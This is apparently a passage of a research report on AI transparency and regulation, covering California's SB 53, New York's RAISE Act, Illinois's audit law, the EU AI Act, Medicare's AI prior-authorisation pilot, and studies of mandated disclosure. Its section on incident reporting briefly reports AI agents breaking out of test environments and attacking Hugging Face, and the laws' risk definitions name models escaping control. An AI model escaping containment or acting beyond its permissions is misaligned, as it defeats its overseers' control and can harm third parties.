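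The duty to comply matters because a company that ignores its own safety framework now risks a penalty, whereas before 2026 it risked embarrassment. Yet the company writes the framework, sets the thresholds and can change both if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a system already on the market and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. The company would have to act if its framework had promised to, but it could avoid that duty by promising little in the framework.

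SB 53 also does less to make companies comparable than its supporters might hope. The bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, according to a legislative staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Two developers could therefore both comply with reports that readers couldn't compare.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, started out stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and share a definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison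 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules. This remaining difference from California's law could matter a good deal, because New York may be able to make its requirements more exact without passing another law.

### A compulsory audit

Illinois is the first state to require AI developers to undergo an outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. The law largely follows California's, but developers don't have to publish and comply with a framework until 2028, when the yearly audit requirement also begins. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026),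 in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a developer that fails to get the audit could pay up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor's report must explain the method, list the people who did the work and disclose their conflicts of interest. These terms are better than most evaluators have negotiated, and a developer can't later withdraw them.

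But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a more agreeable one next time. Brundage's proposal that companies pay for audits without selecting the auditor would close this gap. The auditor also checks only whether the developer complied with the law, including its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. The AFL-CIO's objection to voluntary certificates therefore applies to this compulsory audit too.

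The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and send the same version to the state. The officials who enforce the law are entitled only to the redacted copy, though the law accounts for the possibility that they may sometimes obtain the full report. Illinois made one modest improvement on California by requiring developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that outsiders can verify claims more easily.

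### Powers to test and to forbid

The European Union's AI Act gives officials much more direct power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these don't settle whether the developer has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and it can require access through an API or to the source code. It can fine a company that refuses this access, so it doesn't have to rely on agreements like those Transluce needed with three companies to compare their apps with their APIs.

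The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

When a product needs approval before sale, the company has to persuade the regulator before it can earn anything from it. In the earlier sepsis tool example, a company that kept its test results to itself could still find buyers at a lower price. If the tool needs FDA authorisation, a company that withholds those results from the agency can't sell it in the United States. The FDA can also refuse a product and, in serious cases, order a recall. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and the agency puts many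 of these reports in a public database.

However, authorisation doesn't always require much new evidence. Makers bring most AI devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. When the FDA has cleared a tool, a hospital still needs to ask what the maker compared it with.

### How much of this reaches a health chatbot

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to OpenAI, but they cover almost none of ChatGPT's medical mistakes. All three define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Careless medical advice doesn't qualify because the incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model escaping control, or a model acting without supervision to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would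 count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The requirement of a single incident would exclude it anyway. Suppose a chatbot gave fatal advice to one in a million people who asked it about their health. OpenAI reports that 230 million people ask ChatGPT about their health each week. At that scale, 230 people would die every week. Each death would be a separate incident, so the company would not have to mention any of them in its catastrophic-risk assessments.

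SB 53's ban on misleading statements has similar limits. It covers statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its framework, so a false claim about a HealthBench score would be illegal only under some other law. The law's whistleblower protections cover employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents. They would not protect a doctor who advises OpenAI as a contractor and thinks that ChatGPT misses heart attacks, because legislators removed contractors from the bill.

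One minor but potentially useful requirement is that developers state each model's intended uses, the languages it supports and any general restrictions on its use. The FDA's authority over software depends on intended use, so a developer that listed diagnosis would give the agency a reason to treat its model as a medical device. Developers therefore have an incentive to describe intended uses vaguely.

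| Law | What the company must do | What officials can do | Reach over a general chatbot's health advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and a report on each model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Seek a penalty of up to $1 million | Intended uses and restrictions only |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Write further rules and enforce them | As in California |
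| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Publish a report on each model and report incidents within 72 hours; from 2028, also publish a framework and have a yearly audit | Seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in California |
| EU AI Act, enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Document models; test the most capable ones and reduce systemic risks | Demand access, test, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines | Possible, if the harm to public health is large enough |
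| FDA device review | Obtain authorisation, for most AI devices, before sale; report deaths and serious injuries | Refuse authorisation or order a recall | None while the maker claims no medical purpose |

The EU law is the most likely of these to apply to a chatbot's health advice. Its definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health that can spread at scale, and bad advice to millions of people might well qualify. The voluntary code that many developers use to show compliance focuses on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, but developers who follow it are also supposed to consider other risks, including those to public health. The Commission would still have to decide that medical errors are worth pursuing.

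For now, a hospital's sepsis alarm needs FDA permission, but a chatbot that gives health advice to far more people does not. Supporters of legal duties see this as a gap to fill, while opponents doubt that more FDA review would make patients safer.

### What Medicare knew about its vendors

Opponents have good evidence that review is slow and expensive. Obermeyer put the cost of an FDA application at nearly $1 million, and the agency had authorised no device that uses generative AI by the autumn of 2026. Patients can also die because of the delay. If a good sepsis tool would save ten patients a month, delaying it for a year of review would lead to 120 avoidable deaths, and the review is worthwhile only if it keeps out enough harmful tools to outweigh them.

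They also point out that regulators can be as secretive as companies. One example is WISeR, Medicare's 2026 pilot of prior authorisation, in which doctors ask for approval before giving a treatment. Since January, patients in six states have needed this approval for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections in the spine. Private companies review the requests with AI, and a human clinician must review every denial.

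The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for a treatment, but they lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Poor quality scores also reduce their earnings, but only by 5% to 10%, according to records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). A penalty of that size may not discourage wrongful denials. For example, a company that earned $50 from each of 10,000 justified denials would make $500,000. If it added 2,000 wrongful denials and lost a tenth of them on appeal, it would make $590,000. A 10% penalty would reduce that to $531,000, which is still more than it would have made from the justified denials alone.

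The agency that runs Medicare did notice problems, and quickly. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson (2026) describes letters it sent to four of the six companies in the pilot's first three months:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Some had waited 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters to patients or doctors.
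- Virtix Health, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and its pattern of denials raised questions about whether it was following the rules.
- Innovaccer, in Ohio, had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. The agency threatened to withhold payments.

Genzeon accepted "full responsibility" and reported that it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and technical faults that had not affected clinical review. Oversight ought to work this way. Officials asked specific questions, set deadlines backed by money, and made the companies answer in writing, which someone reading a company's website could not have done.

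But the agency did not tell the public about the letters. EFF sued for the pilot's records in March, and the letters came out on 27 October, when *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of more than 800 pages. By then, some letters were over eight months old. In the meantime, a patient in Ohio waiting for a spinal procedure could not have known that Medicare had the same complaints as her doctor.

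The agency also had reasons to keep quiet. It had designed the pilot and chosen the companies, so publishing a vendor's warnings would have embarrassed them both. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. The agency kept the launch date, and the company planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Congress had little chance to intervene. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending, found that the agency should have submitted the document launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect.

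WISeR slightly complicates the argument on both sides. Medicare's power over the companies came from contracts, as any large customer's would, so the letters also support the view that strong buyers can get answers. The public's power came from the Freedom of Information Act, which applies to federal agencies but not to private buyers, so EFF could not have sued for the same four letters if a private insurer had sent them.

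Even this route has limits. EFF had asked for any tests of the AI's accuracy and bias, but after the first thousand pages it said little was still known about the AI systems themselves. The letters also don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals that Hanson cites, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to receive within about two weeks. Doctors in Ohio told Medicare about patients who were in tears from pain while they waited. This is serious evidence of harm from delay, but it doesn't show how often the software recommended the wrong decision.

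The new state laws would make a lawsuit like EFF's much harder. California and Illinois both exempt companies' reports of critical safety incidents from their public-records laws. California will publish anonymised, combined summaries each year from 2027, so readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not which companies had them. Some secrecy is reasonable when a report describes how to break into a system, but it is harder to justify for a record of late letters and wrongful denials.

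Supporters of regulation can answer that secrecy is a fault in how a regulator behaves, which legislators can correct. The FDA already posts most of its warning letters to companies. A law requiring Medicare to do the same would have put its letters online in the spring at almost no cost.

### Whether voluntary openness delays law or prepares it

Even accurate voluntary disclosure could leave patients worse off if it made legislation less likely. The chemical industry's self-regulation is a well-studied precedent. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association later responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes. Members had to commit to the codes, but in the early years no outsider checked whether they followed them, and the association had no explicit penalties for those that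 didn't.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared the toxic emissions of the programme's members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. The programme had attracted companies that polluted more than others in their line of business, and after joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from a programme's reputation without doing the work.

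Companies that sign up differ from those that don't, so members might have improved even more slowly had they not joined. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for this in a 2013 study that compared plants with similar characteristics. They estimated that the programme raised members' pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. The association had by then begun to require outside certification.

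These researchers could measure the programme's failure only because a 1986 law required plants to report their toxic releases to the government. The plants estimated their own releases, but members and non-members reported the same chemicals in the same format. Nobody could run this study on chatbot companies, because health AI has no equivalent law requiring companies that publish little to report the same errors as those that publish a lot.

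In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz studied whether self-regulation prevents legislation. In their experiments, voters, activists and government officials read about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and then gave their views on regulation. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter laws, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

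This is worrying because officials and activists, who should be hard to placate, reacted in the same direction as ordinary voters. But the participants were responding to descriptions in a survey. In practice, officials also hear from lobbyists and injured patients, and may change their minds after a scandal.

Anthropic published the first prominent AI safety framework in 2023, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish their own. California's SB 53 turned this voluntary practice into a legal duty the following year. In its findings, the state legislature credited the major developers with making voluntary frameworks an industry best practice, but said that "not all developers" were reporting consistently or sufficiently. Lawfare similarly described the law as formalising what a few developers, such as Anthropic, already did, while compelling others to catch up.

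Voluntary practice probably made the law easier to pass. Legislators could see that frameworks were affordable, and companies that already published them had little to lose from a law that also bound their competitors. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or asked for changes.

The experiments and California's history can be reconciled. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found the strongest effect when the whole industry took part, and California's legislators justified SB 53 by pointing to developers that did not. If every developer had published a thorough framework, the legislators would have lost their best argument for a law.

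California's legislators also enacted much less than some of them had wanted. To meet opponents' concerns, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made companies' assessments of risks from internal use confidential. The remaining requirements were close to what the most open companies already did. Illinois then revived the idea of audits, starting in 2028, two years earlier than California had planned.

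Voluntary practice may also have determined which dangers the laws cover. Companies wrote their frameworks mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the three states regulated roughly the same dangers. The laws left out medical errors, which the frameworks had largely ignored. Legislators had their own reasons to worry about catastrophes, so the frameworks don't fully explain what the laws cover, but it is easier to turn an existing document into a legal duty than to create a duty from scratch.

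Legal scholars saw private measures as a second-best option long before these laws. Katyal (2026) did not oppose regulation, but argued in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2019, that because legislators were reluctant to act, the public had to look to companies' codes of conduct, impact statements and whistleblower protection. SB 53 now contains versions of two of these measures, published codes and whistleblower protection, but only for catastrophic risks.

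In health, the rules have recently moved away from compulsion, since HTI-5 removes the duty to disclose facts about predictive tools in hospital software. But OpenAI may have unintentionally made future legislation easier by publishing estimates of how many users show signs of a mental health crisis. A legislature could now order every large developer to publish such estimates, with the method and its error rates, and OpenAI could hardly object that nobody knows how to produce them.

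## The case that disclosure changes little

Sceptics doubt that much would change if a legislature ordered developers to publish such mental health estimates. A worried parent could look up the figure for ChatGPT, but might not know whether 0.15% is high and has no say in how OpenAI trains its models. They think it hardly matters whether a company publishes voluntarily or under a law, because disclosure works only when readers can understand it, have another option and can act.

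### Seeing a system and controlling it

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of transparency. For example, exposure may not influence those who can't be shamed, and it leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and work out why it matters. Even complete access to a system may explain little. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, its engineers could inspect everything but couldn't say exactly where the fault lay.

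Ananny and Crawford want critics to examine the people and institutions around the software. A hospital could read every line of a sepsis tool's code and still not know whether its nurses respond to the alarms. Ananny and Crawford accept that accountability may also require access to code. Their examples show that transparency can fail, but not how often it does.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at Chicago and Michigan, think that disclosure laws nearly always fail when they make a business or professional give people standard information before an unfamiliar decision, such as taking out a mortgage or having prostate surgery. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010), they found several hundred such statutes in just three states, reviewed research on whether disclosures of this kind work, and concluded that they generally don't.

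Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure changes little because too many things have to go right. Legislators must pick the right facts, the company must collect them and state them clearly, and the reader must notice them, understand them and use them to choose better. If each of those six steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed only 26% of the time. They also argue that disclosure laws do harm by driving out better regulation.

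Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) propose instead deciding which problems need regulation and then finding a remedy that would help with each. For a sepsis tool, that might mean a minimum performance standard instead of a longer label.

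Their evidence concerns people who face a decision once or twice in a lifetime and deal with a business that handles it every day. A patient asking a chatbot about chest pain is in much the same position. The argument is considerably weaker for a hospital that buys software every year.

### Three fallacies about AI disclosure

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar doubts to laws that make AI developers describe their training data, such as California's AB 2013. It describes three fallacies as gaps that lawmakers overlook.

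The specification gap is the mismatch between a law's purpose and the information it requires developers to disclose. An auditor who wants to know whether training data represent the population needs the whole dataset or a large random sample, but AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary. Even the full data might mislead her about whether the model is fair, because developers can compensate for unbalanced data by giving extra weight to groups with few examples, and a model trained on balanced data can still be unfair. A patient who fears that a sepsis tool works badly for people like her would learn more from its error rate in that group than from any description of the data.

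The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Many proposals for AI are modelled on nutrition labels, which have been poorly enforced in the United States. In 1994 the FDA sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two main agencies for food labelling nevertheless stopped random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

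AB 2013 puts no agency in charge of enforcement, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A developer that lists copyrighted books among its data gives evidence to authors who might sue, so breaking the disclosure law could cost it less than complying. A health vendor with poor results for children may likewise find it cheaper not to disclose them.

The impact gap occurs when accurate disclosure doesn't change what people or companies do. Readers may not understand the information or may have no better product to switch to, and companies may comply without improving anything. After US law required food makers to declare sesame, an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because makers risked less by overstating its presence than by leaving it off the label. The chatbot equivalent is a permanent notice that any answer may be wrong. The notice is true and protects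 the company, but users learn nothing from it about whether a particular answer is right.

Shen and colleagues are less pessimistic than Ben-Shahar. They want standard formats, an agency with the money to enforce them, and disclosures aimed at journalists, researchers and nonprofits who can explain them to everyone else. This would answer the objection in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. But much of their evidence about impact comes from food and loans, and shows little about how AI companies behave.

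### What vendors told public buyers

More direct evidence comes from software for American state and local governments. The GovAI Coalition, which has more than 600 public bodies as members, asks vendors to complete an AI FactSheet. The form has 23 open-ended questions about how a product works, what data went into it and how well it performs. No law requires vendors to complete it, but in practice they have to do so to join the coalition.

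For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers also scored 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale, using criteria from the Center for Democracy and Technology.

The vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on this. They revealed much less about how they had built the products. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Another 10 named the type of data but rarely its source. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number.

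The vendors' numbers didn't help buyers much either. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and another reported that its product cut the time spent writing reports by 70% to 90%. None of the vendors had tested on a public dataset, so a city choosing between two chatbots couldn't tell whether the one with the higher score was better or had been tested on easier questions. The coalition's reviewers mainly checked that the forms were complete, not that the answers were accurate.

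The interviews help explain the omissions. The coalition keeps a public, searchable registry of FactSheets, so vendors treated the form partly as an advertisement, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". They also expected competitors to read it. Some vendors couldn't answer, because a firm that builds on GPT-4 doesn't know what data OpenAI used. Not every buyer wanted the details. One official didn't care about the programming, only about whether the product solved the problem.

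Even a thin FactSheet can be useful if the buyer uses it to start a discussion with the vendor. One official described a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that the coalition not certify products based on the forms alone, and that agencies follow up with questions, pilots and independent audits. In Bovens's terms, the form becomes part of accountability once a buyer can question the vendor's answers.

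The study didn't measure whether FactSheets changed what anyone bought. Disclosure may also work somewhat better for hospital software, because the federal source attributes were specific and not public, so vendors had less reason to write advertisements or fear competitors.

Disclosure may change little even without a commercial motive. In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of 409 of its own AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that the entries describe technical functions but obscure how much discretion officials keep, what training they need and how they handle uncertain results. They call this "visibility without contestability". Many of the systems may never affect a citizen directly, since 86% are for internal use. But someone who lost a benefit after an official consulted one would need to know whether the official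 could have overruled it.

### Which hospitals test for themselves

A hospital that can't compare vendors' figures can run the tool on its own patients' records and count the errors. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey to study how many hospitals do this. Of 2,425 hospitals, 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested them for bias, that is, whether they worked worse for some groups of patients than for others.

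The low figures probably leave out hospitals that tested only a few of their tools. Using the same survey, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 63% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and another 17% had tested some or a few. By 2024 the share that tested all or most had risen to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. Hospitals answered the 2024 survey between April and September, before vendors had to provide the source attributes, so access to those attributes can't explain the rise.

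The averages hide large differences between hospitals:

| Hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 | Tested all or most models for accuracy | Tested all or most models for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| Customers of the leading record vendor | 80% | 64% |
| Customers of other record vendors | 52% | 45% |

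Nong and her colleagues also found more testing at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that built their own models. Hospitals with less money tend to buy models off the shelf. Nong explained in McDill's *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (2025) that developers may have designed these models for very different patients. These hospitals therefore have the most reason to test their models but are the least likely to do so.

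These are hospitals' own reports, usually from the chief information officer, and only about half of the hospitals replied in 2024. A "test" could mean a careful study of thousands of patients or a quick check of a few dozen. That year, 15% didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy.

The figures also cover only predictive tools, while hospitals have rapidly adopted other kinds. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier, and that 32% had a chatbot for patients. Hospitals with any AI used it, on average, for about nine of the 16 purposes in the survey. Someone has to read the documentation and check the results for each of those products.

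### Restaurant grades and surgeons' report cards

Ben-Shahar's claim that disclosure can't be fixed is too strong if even one scheme clearly works. The best-known candidate began in 1998, when Los Angeles County introduced window cards showing restaurants' hygiene inspection grades. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, that customers became more responsive to differences in hygiene, and that fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants couldn't fully explain the fall in hospital visits, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner.

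In 2019 Daniel Ho (also one of Shen's co-authors) and two colleagues re-examined the health result with more data and seriously challenged it. They pointed out that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the cards appeared, and that food poisoning then fell by similar amounts in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. The cards may therefore have prevented little or no illness. The higher inspection scores are better evidence that restaurants responded, although inspectors may also have become more generous once a restaurant could lose its A over a single point.

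Report cards on heart surgery had worse effects. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's and surgeon's death rates after coronary bypass operations. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* describes how supporters of such report cards expected them to help patients find the best surgeons, while sceptics feared that surgeons would turn away the sickest patients to protect their rankings.

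In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used Medicare data to study the effects of hospital report cards. The report cards improved the matching of patients with hospitals. But hospitals also performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards didn't count. Overall, they found that spending rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients, at least in the short run.

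A surgeon's death rate can fall while more patients die. Suppose she operates on 80 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and 20 severely ill ones, of whom 10% die. On average she loses 3.6 patients in 100. If she turns away ten of the severely ill, she loses 2.6 in 90, and her death rate falls from 3.6% to 2.9%. But if 20% of the ten she refused, or two patients, die under other treatment, deaths among all 100 rise from 3.6 to 4.6. The two states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, which reduces the incentive to refuse severely ill patients, though a surgeon can notice frailty that the formula misses.

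Restaurants could also manipulate their grades, perhaps by cleaning up just before an inspection, but they couldn't raise them by refusing hungry customers. The contrast suggests four conditions under which disclosure is likely to work:

1. Readers get a result they can understand when they are making a choice.
2. They have a reasonable alternative.
3. Someone other than the seller measures every seller in the same way.
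4. The easiest way to improve the result is to improve the product.

The third condition requires wide participation as well as a common measure. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, reports that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade when Maricopa County in Arizona made its hygiene grades voluntary in 2011.

### The patient, the clinician and the purchasing committee

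A patient using a chatbot can switch to one of many others in seconds. But the evidence she needs is in a system card that she'll probably never read, and the company usually ran the tests itself. Transluce tested every model on the same simulated users, and an outside body could turn results like these into a simple grade that appears in the app.

A grade for medical chatbots would need a carefully chosen measure. If the grade counted only missed emergencies, and 50 of every 1,000 users needed emergency care, a chatbot that sent all 1,000 to hospital would get a perfect grade despite sending 950 people there unnecessarily. The grade would have to count needless alarms too. Even then, it would describe the chatbot's average performance, and a patient would still have to decide whether to trust the answer she was given.

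The main obstacle for a clinician at the bedside is that she can't choose the tool. The hospital has already bought the sepsis tool, so a general account of its training data gives her little to act on. This may be one reason clinicians seldom opened the source attributes. She can still ignore an alert or order another test, so it would help her to know that the tool hasn't received this patient's latest blood result, or that it often fails in patients with his condition. The FDA's advice that software should show clinicians what information is missing for the current patient is therefore more useful to her than most published documentation.

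The hospital's purchasing committee is the reader most likely to benefit from disclosure, because it can ask questions before the hospital signs anything and insist on a local trial. But its options may still be limited. Chang and colleagues report that in 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from the company that supplies their electronic records, which they can't easily replace.

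Large hospital systems often have staff who can read a vendor's documentation critically, but they can also test the tool themselves. A small independent hospital depends much more on the documentation and is less likely to have anyone who can judge it. It may still benefit if the vendor sells everyone the same tool and improves it for fear of losing a large customer. But this doesn't help when a fault affects patients the large customer rarely sees. For example, a tool that misses sepsis in elderly farm workers could satisfy every big-city hospital that tested it.

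## Do companies publish what matters when nothing compels them?

A purchasing committee may know which facts it needs about a sepsis tool but find that the vendor has published none of them. Several research teams have measured how common such gaps are by listing the facts a company ought to disclose and searching for each one. On this evidence, developers of general AI models publish what their models can do much more readily than how those models fail. Many makers of medical products publish little about either.

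### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept these commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check by searching the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. Two of the researchers scored every company on every indicator, agreeing 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

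The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

Companies scored worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 got nothing. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right, because five companies with at most 66.7% each would bring the average to no more than 20.8%.)

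A zero for weight security is hard to interpret because the companies had promised to protect their weights, not to publish how they do it, and a company with excellent security might prefer to say nothing about it. The eight zeros for rewarding outsiders who report flaws are more damning, since a reward can't attract reports if nobody has heard of it.

Only one of the eight commitments was to publish information, so it is the fairest test of openness. It covered models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate uses. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities. But even OpenAI, the top scorer, earned no point for reporting its flagship model's limitations or appropriate uses, which a doctor would probably look up first.

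The scoring was lenient in places because the commitments were vague. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that undermined it. For example, Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation.

### A falling transparency index

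*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, from the data behind a model to the way people use it. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in the first edition in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

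Part of the fall probably reflects a harder test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. In earlier years a company could get a point for saying that its language model could generate text, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports about themselves, down from 74% the year before. This matters because companies often reveal previously unpublished facts in these reports. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled.

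A harder test can't explain all the changes in scores, though. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72, while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral fell from 55 to 18. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but later stopped. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points, which the new indicators could easily account for. The safest conclusion is that a few companies became much more secretive, IBM and Writer became more open, and the others changed too little to show in the index.

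The 2025 results are more informative about what companies publish than about the trend:

| Information about the flagship model | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning the capability tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning the risk tests | 1 |
| Tests of whether the safeguards work | 3 |
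| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |

Wan and colleagues argue that companies disclose more about capabilities than risks because a good capability score helps sell the model, while a disclosed risk could help someone sue. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI. The problem in the last row also affects medical scores, because any developer can train a model on a published test such as HealthBench.

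The index is a poor guide to openness about health. OpenAI's score fell 14 points in 2025, the same year it published estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI discloses much more than Anthropic about effects on mental health, but the index had no indicator for this.

The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, and the four business-focused companies averaged more than twice the score of companies that serve both businesses and the public. This supports the argument that buyers can get companies to disclose information. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about them. The evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only four business-focused companies and one of them, Amazon, scored 39. It is consistent with the view that hospitals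 can get more information from a vendor than patients can.

Published facts can also go out of date. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency* describes "documentation drift", in which a company updates a model but not its documentation. Anthropic once released a much-improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet without explaining what it had changed, and developers began calling it Claude 3.6 to tell the two versions apart. A hospital that had tested the first version would have needed to know that its test results might no longer apply.

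Companies sometimes volunteer bad news. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that developers, the companies the agents had attacked, government evaluators and independent researchers disclosed recent cases in which AI agents broke out of test environments. Several places had laws requiring incident reports, but California officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold. So a reporting law can miss incidents that companies disclose voluntarily, at least when legislators draw it too narrowly.

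### What companies told the G7

The Group of Seven (G7) large economies instead asked companies to describe their own practices. In 2023 it agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, then designed a standard questionnaire about how organisations follow the code. Organisations answer voluntarily, and the OECD publishes their answers.

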